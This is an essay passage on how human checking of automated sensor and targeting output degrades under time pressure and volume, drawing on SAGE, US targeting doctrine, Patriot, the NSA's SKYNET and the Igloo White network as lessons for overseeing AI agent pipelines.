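# Human oversight at speed: lessons for AI agents from automated sensing and targeting, 1967 to 2026

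## The chain from sensor to decision, and where people check it

Since the 1950s, armed forces have built systems that find possible threats or targets in radar returns, photographs and other sensor data faster than people could by hand, and they have kept people to check the output. The sensor-to-decision chain has six steps: collecting the data, picking out candidates, checking them, deciding, acting, and checking the result. A candidate is anything the system puts forward for a decision, such as a suspected truck, an incoming missile or a building. Vetting is the human check of a candidate before anyone acts on it.

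Users of AI agents now face a version of the same arrangement. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing code, sending a message or making a payment. An AI agent pipeline is one or more agents whose proposed or completed actions pass through automatic and human checks. Here too, actions can arrive faster than people can read them. The military version is decades older, has left a longer record, and is still in dispute. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this problem.

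### SAGE

The first large computerised chain was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which the US Air Force built to defend against Soviet bombers. It was meant to speed up tracking. In an Air Force film transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2017), the narrator warns that bombers "could be in on us before we could determine their tracks". Radars sent reports over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer tracked the aircraft in its sector and worked out guidance for interceptors. The first computer went into service in July 1958, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which led the design, counts 24 direction centres at full deployment in 1963. By then the main threat had shifted to missiles, which arrive much sooner than bombers. *Sage*, an account by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers who worked on the system, reports that each centre held more than a hundred officers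 and airmen, and that "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment" were left to people. An operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number (Computer History Museum, *A SAGE Defense*). But the screen showed a filtered picture, which the computer refreshed every two and a half seconds, so the operator's judgement already depended on what the computer selected.

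### One candidate from detection to assessment

Suppose a surveillance aircraft picks up something in a valley that may be a mobile missile launcher or a lorry. Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, sets out what should happen next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is a detailed public version for the United States. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on documents that Bloomberg saw, reports that the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the service has worked the joint changes into its own targeting doctrine. The steps in the 2018 edition still show most clearly where people fit in the chain.

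Before detection, people decide where the sensors will look. The sensors then sweep that area, and software can flag shapes, movements or signals that fit a pattern. An analyst sees each detection as a mark on a map, perhaps with an image, and judges whether it deserves more attention. If the software fails to flag a launcher, no mark appears and nobody later in the chain will check it.

Identification means determining what the object is and exactly where it is. Software can match an image against known types, combine reports from several sensors, or send an electronic query that a friendly aircraft would answer. The analyst looks at the pictures, the signals and the record of movement. The value of this step depends on whether the analyst has an independent check, meaning one that uses data or methods other than those that produced the candidate. An intercepted radio signal from the valley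 would qualify, but a second look at the same blurred image would not.

If the object still looks like a launcher, someone nominates it as a target. The nomination comes with an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the object. Staff check that the folder is complete and that striking the object would serve the commander's aims. Automated tools are quickly being added to this step. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one of them. The Maven Smart System, a digital map and control platform, already runs in every regional US command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

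Vetting in American doctrine has a narrow meaning: an optional review in which intelligence agencies check what a target is and whether civilians also use it. The commander requests it for targets at high risk of being mischaracterised. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that "significantly strains" the agencies' capacity and takes effort away from the risky cases. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking whether it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can check coordinates against the list instantly, but it catches only places that somebody has listed. Because validation mostly checks compliance with rules, a board that accepts a lorry as a launcher may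 apply every rule correctly and still approve the wrong object.

Before approval, planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. Software does much of this calculation well, but the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone. The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets. By this point staff have condensed each target's folder into a brief, and the commander normally hears only a summary of the plan. The commander therefore sees less about each candidate target than anyone else in the chain, despite having the most authority. This is normal in large organisations, but it is a reason not to count the commander's signature as another check on whether the object in the valley is a launcher.

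During the action, a machine may guide the weapon while a crew or controller watches for changes, and checks on the target's identity are supposed to continue throughout. Assessment comes last. The first assessment confirms that the weapon hit the target and roughly estimates the damage. Later assessments cover how the weapon performed, harm to civilians and whether to strike again. Sensors and software can compare images from before and after, but a lorry burning at the launcher's coordinates looks at first like a successful strike. A wrong candidate that passes vetting and leads to action is an escaped error, and the share of wrong candidates that vetting stops is its catch rate.

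How much of this happens depends on the time available. Deliberate targets are chosen and prepared by planners before an operation, such as a launcher's home base. Dynamic targets are found and struck during one, such as the launcher in the valley. For dynamic targets, the doctrine compresses the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before the strike. They also note that a single aircraft with sensors and weapons may be able to do everything from detection to the first assessment, with much shorter coordination and approval. That saves minutes, but it can also leave every check relying on the same sensors, so that no check is independent.

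### Approval and veto

A person can check a system's decisions in two ways. Under review by consent, the system acts only after a person approves, while under review by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, illustrate both with Patriot, an American air defence missile system. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, so the missile launches if the operator is busy or unsure and does nothing.

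American policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, has its own terms for this. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises them, a semi-autonomous weapon has a "human in the loop", a human-supervised one has a "human on the loop" who can monitor and halt it, and a fully autonomous one selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The first two correspond roughly to consent and exception. People routinely confuse the terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the labels also hide a good deal of variation. An operator who approves every launch after a glance is still formally in the loop. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite available evidence against it, can weaken a consent step even if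 the procedure stays the same.

An older version of the directive shows when the Department of Defense thought a human veto could replace human approval. It allowed human-supervised weapons to defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to target people. This permission covered weapons, not programs that only write the target list, which come earlier in the chain. The House Armed Services Committee wants to close that gap with a bill that would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

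### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A system that picks out candidates can err by missing a real launcher or by flagging a lorry, which is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent or irrelevant cases that the system wrongly flags. Reviewers tend to care more about precision, the share of flagged candidates that are correct. The two measures are easy to confuse, but a system can have a low false alarm rate and still have very poor precision.

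An invented example shows why. Let a sensor network watch 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The base rate, the share of all observed cases that really are what the system is looking for, is 1 per cent. The software flags 90 of the 100 launchers and misses ten. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 other vehicles, which makes 495 false alarms. The analysts receive 585 candidates, and only 90 of them, about 15 per cent, are launchers. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$,

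$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

Precision rises to about 82 per cent when the same software, with the same $d$ and $f$, is used where one vehicle in five is a launcher. A good score on a test range with many launchers is therefore weak evidence of how precise the software will be in a valley where nearly every vehicle is a lorry.

Designers can usually make a system flag things more readily, which reduces misses but raises false alarms, or less readily, which does the opposite. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Bertuccelli (2004) guessed in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides on Patriot crews, that failing to launch against a missile could kill thousands of people, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A crew that believed those figures would accept many false alarms. The balance is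 different in offensive targeting, where acting on a false alarm may mean striking a building full of civilians. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged in a 2016 manual that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions", a passage that Aftergood (2016) publicized in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

### Where the hurry comes from

Tempo pressure is pressure to decide faster. It can come from an approaching threat, a growing queue or an order to keep up a rate. The source matters because the people in charge can slow down much more in some of these cases than in others.

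An approaching missile leaves almost no time for checking. Bertuccelli gives flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four for another. He allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch, the likely impact point and the identity of the object, and another 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load its data. On a three-minute flight, that leaves one to two minutes, part of which the interceptor needs for its own flight. The crew cannot extend this time, so waiting for certainty may mean letting the missile land.

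A queue forms when candidates arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, even if no single candidate is urgent. Each new one leaves less time for the others. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles at once. Performance was clearly worse with 16, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two, so the number of missiles to watch hurt performance even at the slower pace. Managers can respond to a queue by adding reviewers, raising the threshold for flagging, or letting low-priority candidates wait. The American rule that reserves vetting for risky targets is one such option, but it depends on somebody recognising the risky ones before the review.

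A commander can also create time pressure by demanding a large number of strikes. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners can prepare deliberate targets long before a war. It does roughly indicate the pace a staff would have to sustain once the prepared list ran out. Someone chooses the required rate and can lower it, unlike the flight time of a missile. The argument for review by exception is therefore much weaker here than in missile defence, even if the analysts feel equally rushed.

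### Evidence, and the shortage of error rates

Several kinds of evidence show how well human checking works, and each has limits. Theory can show what must follow if certain assumptions hold. Campaign records show a whole system operating at full scale, but the people who ran the campaign usually wrote them. Accident investigators reconstruct a few minutes in great detail, nearly always from cases that ended badly. Performance data measure accuracy only under the conditions of the test. Insiders can describe what reviewers did in practice, but outsiders struggle to verify their accounts. A disputed inquiry at least shows which facts each side will defend. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually rely on volunteers who know that no lives are at stake.

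Almost none of this yields an error rate, because calculating one requires knowing what every candidate actually was, including those that reviewers rejected. The SAGE engineers knew this in their trials of 1955 and 1956 because the organisers had sent the attackers themselves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory records that 50 aircraft flew mock attacks on Boston and that 24 of the 62 defending interceptors succeeded. In war, nobody supplies this information. Bertuccelli's slides quote a Patriot officer who believed that the system could shoot down anything that flies, next to an MIT professor, Theodore Postol, who put its intercept rate at "possibly even 0%". They disagreed about whether missiles had hit other missiles in the open sky. It is harder to establish whether a destroyed building was correctly identified in its target folder, and often nobody checks.

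## How a rising number of candidates reduces checking

Error rates from the field are scarce, so it is best to start with arithmetic. It can show what would have to be true for checking not to get worse as the number of candidates rises, though not how well any real staff checked their candidates.

Let $R$ be the number of reviewers, $H$ the hours each one works in a day and $N$ the number of candidates that reach them that day. If they share the work evenly and do nothing else, the review time for each candidate is

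$$t = \frac{RH}{N}.$$

Some of the candidates are wrong. If $p$ is the precision, there are $N(1-p)$ wrong ones. Vetting stops a share $c$ of these, the catch rate, so the number of escaped errors in a day is

$$E = N(1-p)(1-c).$$

A hypothetical staff of 20 reviewers working eight-hour shifts has 9,600 minutes a day for checking. That allows 192 minutes per candidate at 50 candidates a day, but only 9.6 minutes at 1,000 a day. The example also assumes that 10% of candidates are wrong at either volume, and that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones at the lower volume but only 30% at the higher volume, because each review is shorter. At 50 candidates a day, five are wrong and reviewers miss an average of one every two days. At 1,000 a day, 100 are wrong and reviewers miss an average of 70 every day.

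Twenty times the volume has led to 140 times as many escaped errors. Volume alone would have multiplied them by 20, even if the reviewers had stayed as careful as before. The lower catch rate accounts for the other factor of seven, and hiring can undo only that part of the increase. With 400 reviewers, enough to restore the 192 minutes, ten errors would still escape every day. To get back to one every two days, the staff would have to stop 99.5 per cent of wrong candidates.

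### Why shorter reviews catch less

A reviewer with three hours to check a suspected launcher can compare the image with last week's, ask whether anyone intercepted a radio signal, and telephone a unit that knows the road. With ten minutes, the reviewer can only look at the image again. When time is short, reviewers drop the slow checks first, and those tend to be the ones that bring in new information. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, describes a similar limit. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over at once can act only "on the basis of minimum information". Officers in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name (ZNetwork's *Escape Velocity*, citing +972 Magazine).

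How steeply the catch rate falls depends on the task, and only experiments can measure it. For illustration, suppose the catch rate follows the curve $c = 0.9\,(1-e^{-t/24})$, with $t$ in minutes and $e$ about 2.718. Reviewers would miss a tenth of the errors even with unlimited time, and a 24-minute review would catch a little under two thirds of the rest. The same 20 reviewers would then get these results.

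| Candidates a day | Minutes for each | Catch rate | Wrong candidates stopped | Escaped errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 192 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 48 | 0.78 | 16 | 4 |
| 500 | 19 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.30 | 30 | 70 |

The reviewers stop more errors on the busy day than on the quiet one, so a manager who counts only rejections would mistakenly think that vetting had improved. On this curve, the reviewers can stop at most 36 errors a day however many candidates arrive, so beyond a certain volume nearly every additional wrong candidate gets through.

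The curve may be too pessimistic for some tasks. Having more candidates does not weaken an automatic check, such as the one against the no-strike list. Reviewers can also spend more time on doubtful candidates than on others. This helps a good deal if they can tell early which candidates are doubtful, but hardly at all if the wrong candidates look as convincing as the right ones.

### How wider surveillance adds errors

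The example took precision as given, but precision depends on the base rate $b$, the detection rate $d$ and the false alarm rate $f$, as in the earlier case of the 10,000 vehicles. If sensors observe $M$ cases, the software flags $Mbd$ real targets and $M(1-b)f$ others. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so it does not depend on $M$, but the number of wrong candidates does. If a force doubles the area it watches and the base rate stays the same, precision does not change, but reviewers receive twice as many wrong candidates. The number of errors that escape review is $M(1-b)f(1-c)$. When real targets are rare, $1-b$ is close to one, so this number depends almost entirely on how much the system observes, how often it raises a false alarm and how well people check.

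### SKYNET

In 2015, The Intercept published real figures for a system of this kind, in slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The slides describe SKYNET, a program that searched phone records from Pakistan for people whose movements and calls resembled those of couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports 55 million users, but the NSA's slides, titled *SKYNET*, refer to about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, and one person may have several.

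The analysts had seven known courier phones. They removed one at a time, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested whether it could find the missing phone among 100,000 random ones, which they assumed were innocent. Their better method, a random forest, combines the outputs of many simple decision rules. When they set it to miss half the couriers, it had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent. They then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, again with half the couriers missed.

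Across 55 million phones, the higher false alarm rate means about 99,000 false alarms, as Popular Science calculated, and the lower rate means about 4,400. Precision depends on how many courier phones there were, which the slides do not give. If there were 1,000, the classifier would find 500 of them, and its precision would be about 0.5 per cent at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower. If there were only 100, the figures would be about 0.05 and 1 per cent. Assuming 1,000 courier phones, the assumed staff of 20, taking 192 minutes over each candidate, would need 98 working days to check the 4,900 candidates at the lower rate and almost eight years to check the 99,500 at the higher rate.

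The measured rates are also uncertain. The lower one corresponds to eight phones in the test set of 100,000. The miss rate is based on seven couriers, and finding four of seven is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected to the small number of known cases, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it was trained on. The slides show that the analysts held out each courier in turn, which answers the second objection but not the first. Ball later told SC Magazine, for *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, that the algorithm was good but the data and validation were inadequate.

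An analyst would start at the top of the ranking instead of checking every phone above a threshold. The NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, against an expected 0.64 in a random draw, so the classifier had clearly picked up something. But existing surveillance reflects the agency's earlier suspicions and does not establish that anyone was a courier, and the other 479 phones remain unexplained. The top-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. He denied belonging to al-Qaeda, though The Intercept noted that he seemed to be on a watch list already. If his denial is true, he was a false alarm for an analyst looking for al-Qaeda members but a fair result for one looking for people in touch with its leaders. Judging whether a system's candidates are correct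 therefore requires being clear about whom it is meant to find.

The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's output, and nobody outside the agency knows what happened to the list. Its former director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not speaking of this program. A courier may also be more useful to follow than to kill. Martin Robbins of the Guardian disputed the more alarming press accounts, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* noted. A second set of slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier models among several kinds of analysis and gives a "human in the loop" the job of evaluating and prioritising travel reports. The slides are evidence that a human check was planned, but they do not establish how long it took, how many errors it stopped or whether any strike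 followed from it.

### Queues and full workloads

Daily averages hide another problem, which is that candidates arrive in bursts. A reviewer who has nothing to do at nine o'clock cannot save that time for the rush at eleven. For a single reviewer, if candidates arrive at random and review times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

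where $s$ is the average length of a review and $\rho$ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work fills. With ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 10 minutes at half load, 40 minutes at 80 per cent, 90 minutes at 90 per cent and 190 minutes at 95 per cent. The last step adds less than 6 per cent to the work and more than doubles the delay. Several reviewers who share one queue wait less at the same load, because one of them is more likely to be free, but their delay also climbs steeply as they near full load. A staff that looks efficient because it is never idle is therefore one that cannot absorb a bad morning.

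When candidates arrive faster than staff can check them, the backlog keeps growing. If 1,000 candidates arrived each day and the assumed staff of 20 spent 192 minutes on each, they would finish 50 a day and fall another 950 behind. They could let the candidates wait, drop some unread, or spend less time checking each one.

Waiting matters little when the target is a fixed installation, but a lot when it is a launcher that can drive away. Dropping cases means giving up some real targets. Under review by consent, waiting and dropping cases have no further consequences. Under review by exception, both are much worse, because the system acts unchecked on any candidate that a reviewer doesn't review before the veto period ends.

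Checking less is tempting under either arrangement because the usual figures do not show it. Everyone can see a long queue or a pile of discarded cases, but a two-minute approval looks the same in the log as a two-hour one. A commander who watches only the backlog will probably push reviewers towards shorter checks without ordering them. Logging the time spent on each case would help, though a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

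### When a second reviewer adds little

Having two people check each candidate can catch more errors. If each reviewer caught 30 per cent of wrong candidates and they made their mistakes independently, 49 of the 100 wrong candidates on the busy day would get through instead of 70. More could get through when both reviewers look at the same faulty data, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

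Suppose that a share $h$ of wrong candidates look right in the shared file, for instance because the database has the wrong occupant for a building. A reviewer who has only the file cannot catch these. For the others, each reviewer has a chance $r$ of noticing the error. With $k$ reviewers, the share of wrong candidates that escapes is

$$h + (1-h)(1-r)^k.$$

Let $h$ be 0.6 and $r$ be 0.75. One reviewer then catches 30 per cent of errors, as before. A second reviewer reduces the escaped errors only from 70 to about 63 per cent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring them below 60 per cent. If the second reviewer comes from the existing staff, each reviewer also has half as long for each candidate. An independent check, such as telephoning someone who can see the building, reduces $h$, but it is one of the first things a hurried reviewer gives up.

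According to the second set of SKYNET slides, for example, analysts should examine a flagged phone's travel, its contacts and any signs of shared handsets, then compare it with other known and suspected phones. Most of this information comes from the same call records that produced the candidate. Zaidan's phone would have looked just as suspicious after these checks, but a search for his name would have shown that he was a journalist.

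Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a backup for the rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. When the main ring failed, it led the backup to fail too. Managers had also approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup. A reviewer who expects a colleague to look at the same file later may similarly relax, so that $r$ falls as $k$ rises.

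### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even reviewers who have enough time may lose the ability to do the job, and Bainbridge's paper explains why. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, and then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. One of the remaining jobs is monitoring the machine, which requires knowledge that people used to gain by doing the work. Skills fade without practice, and Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, experience that their successors would lack. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on human training, because operators rarely get to practise on them.

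Attention also fails when there is too little to find. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Precision and the catch rate in the arithmetic above are therefore not independent. As software improves, reviewers meet fewer errors and may stop looking for them. Better software still lets fewer errors through. At 1,000 candidates a day and a precision of 99.9 per cent, only one error a day escapes even if reviewers catch nothing. But nobody would notice that the human check had stopped working until precision dropped.

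Bainbridge argues that if a computer decides faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, the person cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be relied on. She calls this monitoring "an impossible task". Where people must follow the details, she proposes making the computer decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

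"Impossible" is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A reviewer can see that the supposed launcher is carrying furniture without repeating the software's calculation. Her argument is strongest where a candidate is only a score built from dozens of weak signals, as in SKYNET, because the reviewer then has no object to look at.

Some of the research Bainbridge reviewed suggests that busy people do not always defer to machines. In a study by H. W. Sinaiko, operators let the computer make most of the assignments when the load was light but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. In another, by A. R. Ephrath, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the aid. A heavy load may therefore lead people to distrust a machine or to accept its output without checking,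 and in both cases they have less time to find out whether it is right.

### Perrow on tight coupling

Once an error gets past a check, its consequences depend on how much time remains to correct it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this a central part of *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he sorts systems by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, delay is impossible, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. When a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because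 they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and made matters worse. More than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen what the others had missed. Because the newcomer had not spent those two hours forming the same wrong picture, this was a more independent check than another look by the people already in the room.

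A targeting chain can become more tightly coupled without any change in equipment. While the queue is short, an analyst can put a puzzling candidate aside, and an officer can call back a nomination. As volume rises, those pauses disappear. Perrow also points to a dilemma over who should decide. A fast process needs central control, because only the people at the top see the whole, but unexpected interactions need decisions by the people close to them. His theory explains less about the 70 errors in the example. Perrow separates system accidents from the far more common failures of a single component, which are preventable and become more likely under pressure to produce. A tired analyst's approval of a lorry is a component failure. Such errors are not inevitable, because a lower quota would prevent many of them.

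The main objection to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations". They observed American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. They credited training, a high priority on safety, constant learning from mistakes, and a willingness to let experienced people at the scene override the rules. If they are right, a good organisation can keep its catch rate high even in a complex system under time pressure.

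Leveson and colleagues think that Perrow and the reliability researchers both classified their cases badly. Perrow put nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. He conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He also treated redundancy as the main way to make a system safer and overlooked simpler designs. But air traffic control, the reliability researchers' favourite example, does not refute him, because it is safe as a result of its designers deliberately making it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

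That reply is convincing, and it weakens Perrow's claim about inevitability more than his claim about coupling. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories against near misses in the American nuclear forces and judged the optimistic one inadequate. But Leveson and colleagues note that one could read the same record as proof of robust defences. The carriers are even weaker evidence for the optimistic theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. In war, the crew has to follow a timetable set by others. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accident rates in peace and in combat, and found none.

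## Campaign records: the Igloo White sensor network, 1967 to 1973

The US Air Force compiled many combat statistics for Igloo White, the sensor network it used to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The trail was a web of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, ordered the network in September 1966 after losing faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. *Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971* (Shields, 1971), an internal Air Force history, dates the network's start to 1 December 1967. From November 1968 it supported a series of bombing campaigns called Commando Hunt, which peaked in the dry seasons, when trucks could use the roads. North Vietnam's invasion of the South in spring 1972 drew the aircraft away, and the sensor operation dwindled and stopped. In March 1973 an Air Force headquarters moved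 into the network's surveillance centre.

### From sensor to strike

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along the roads. Acoustic sensors carried microphones and either hung in the trees by parachute or stuck in the ground. Seismic sensors, the most common kind, buried themselves on landing and registered vibration. Aircraft dropped over 20,000 sensors on Laos, and 80 per cent of them worked after the drop, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Far fewer were active at once, because the batteries ran down within weeks and each sensor needed its own radio address. The early equipment was limited to 837 active sensors, according to another internal history, *Igloo White, July 1968-December 1969* (Caine, 1970).

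A relay aircraft circling overhead picked up the signals and sent them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. At first 40 to 60 per cent of the data was lost on the way, but by early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 per cent. Computers at the centre counted how often each sensor went off in each minute, and every five minutes they printed the counts for the previous 40 minutes. An analyst looked for neighbouring sensors that had gone off in order along the string, which meant something was probably travelling down the road. The known distances between the sensors gave its speed, and the number and duration of the signals suggested how many trucks there were.

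From November 1969, Operation Commando Bolt used these patterns to predict convoy movements. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at screens showing a map of the road, on which a "worm" moved at the convoy's computed speed. The computer kept updating when the convoy would reach several preset points. The officers chose a point and told waiting aircraft when to bomb it. Crews with long-range radio navigation could do this at night and through cloud. They generally dropped cluster bombs that covered about 3,000 feet of road and 1,100 feet on either side, because the sensors could not locate a truck exactly.

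At best, strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Response was much slower in DART II, a separate operation that used the same kinds of sensors in South Vietnam. Shields records that artillery there took 20 minutes on average to open fire and that aircraft usually came only after long delays.

### What the analysts checked

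The two Commando Bolt officers first decided whether a set of signals was valid. They could compare the signals with those from other sensors, or ask a technician to listen through a microphone on the string. The technician's verdict appeared on the printout as a letter, such as T for truck, A for aircraft or V for voices. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that airmen at the centre could not listen to the microphones directly, but Caine, who wrote while the system was running, describes specialists there who did. Listening was a more independent check than comparing two seismic sensors, because a clap of thunder can set off both sensors but a listener can recognise the sound.

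In 1971 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, noted that the military mainly used such sensors where it treated any movement as hostile (*Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*). Nobody had to decide whose truck a sensor had detected, so the analysts had an easier job than someone who must tell a missile launcher from a truck. But if a strike destroyed a civilian truck, the records would show a success.

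The final check before a strike varied. Normally a spotter aircraft flew to the place and confirmed the target by eye, according to GAO. In Commando Bolt strikes through cloud, crews bombed a predicted position, so the officers at the screens made the last judgement about whether a truck was there. If no truck appeared while the crews were waiting, they bombed a fixed target from a daily list instead, according to a report on the 1970–71 campaign by Project CHECO (2020), the Air Force's wartime history programme. The report went online decades after the campaign.

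Wind, rain, thunder, earth tremors, animals (especially frogs), and American bombs and shells could all set off a seismic sensor. When the Marines used sensors to defend their besieged base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, air strikes and artillery set off so many that the analysts could not log them all. Looking for movement along a string of sensors helped, because a truck sets off neighbouring sensors in turn, while rain is likely to set them off together.

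It is hard to establish how often the analysts still made mistakes. Seventh Air Force, the command that ran the air war from Saigon, compared their truck counts with spotter pilots' sightings. Caine reports that its November 1969 study found the two very close, with slight overcounting of large convoys. The study is good evidence that analysts could read the signals from a real convoy, but weaker evidence about false detections, because a pilot who sees only jungle canopy cannot tell an empty road from a hidden truck.

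A ten-day trial in January 1970 came closer to a proper test. Spotter crews with portable receivers picked up 31 signal sequences that indicated trucks. They or another aircraft investigated 15 of these and saw 31 trucks. Shields reports the number of trucks but not how many of the 15 sequences led to a sighting, so precision is unknown even for this small sample.

In another trial, in 1971, technicians heard trucks 6 per cent of the time when they switched on microphones in truck parks at random, and 50 per cent of the time when they listened only after a nearby engine detector had gone off. The detector had raised the base rate among the cases they checked, so an hour of listening found about eight times as many trucks. The other half of the alerts may have been false, or the engines may have stopped before anyone tuned in.

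Stories of deliberate deception are popular but poorly documented. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that North Vietnamese troops herded animals along the route and hung pails of urine from branches, but it gives no source. Urine would have affected only the chemical "people sniffers", not the sensors that tracked trucks. Prisoners and defectors told American interrogators that guides had instructed them to walk quietly, whisper, and cut firewood instead of snapping it, and that soldiers burned the sensors they found or stabbed them with bayonets. They seem to have thought that the devices mainly picked up sound. These interviews are good evidence of sabotage, but there is only weak evidence that anyone faked traffic. However, none of those interviewed had worked with the truck units, whose drivers may have known other tricks.

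### More detections than anyone could use

There were too many truck movements for the centre to pass on every one, so in March 1968 it began reporting only significant groups of trucks. Its managers hoped this would give analysts more time to study terrain, weather and traffic. The change did not solve the problem further down the chain, where an airborne command post had to find aircraft for each target.

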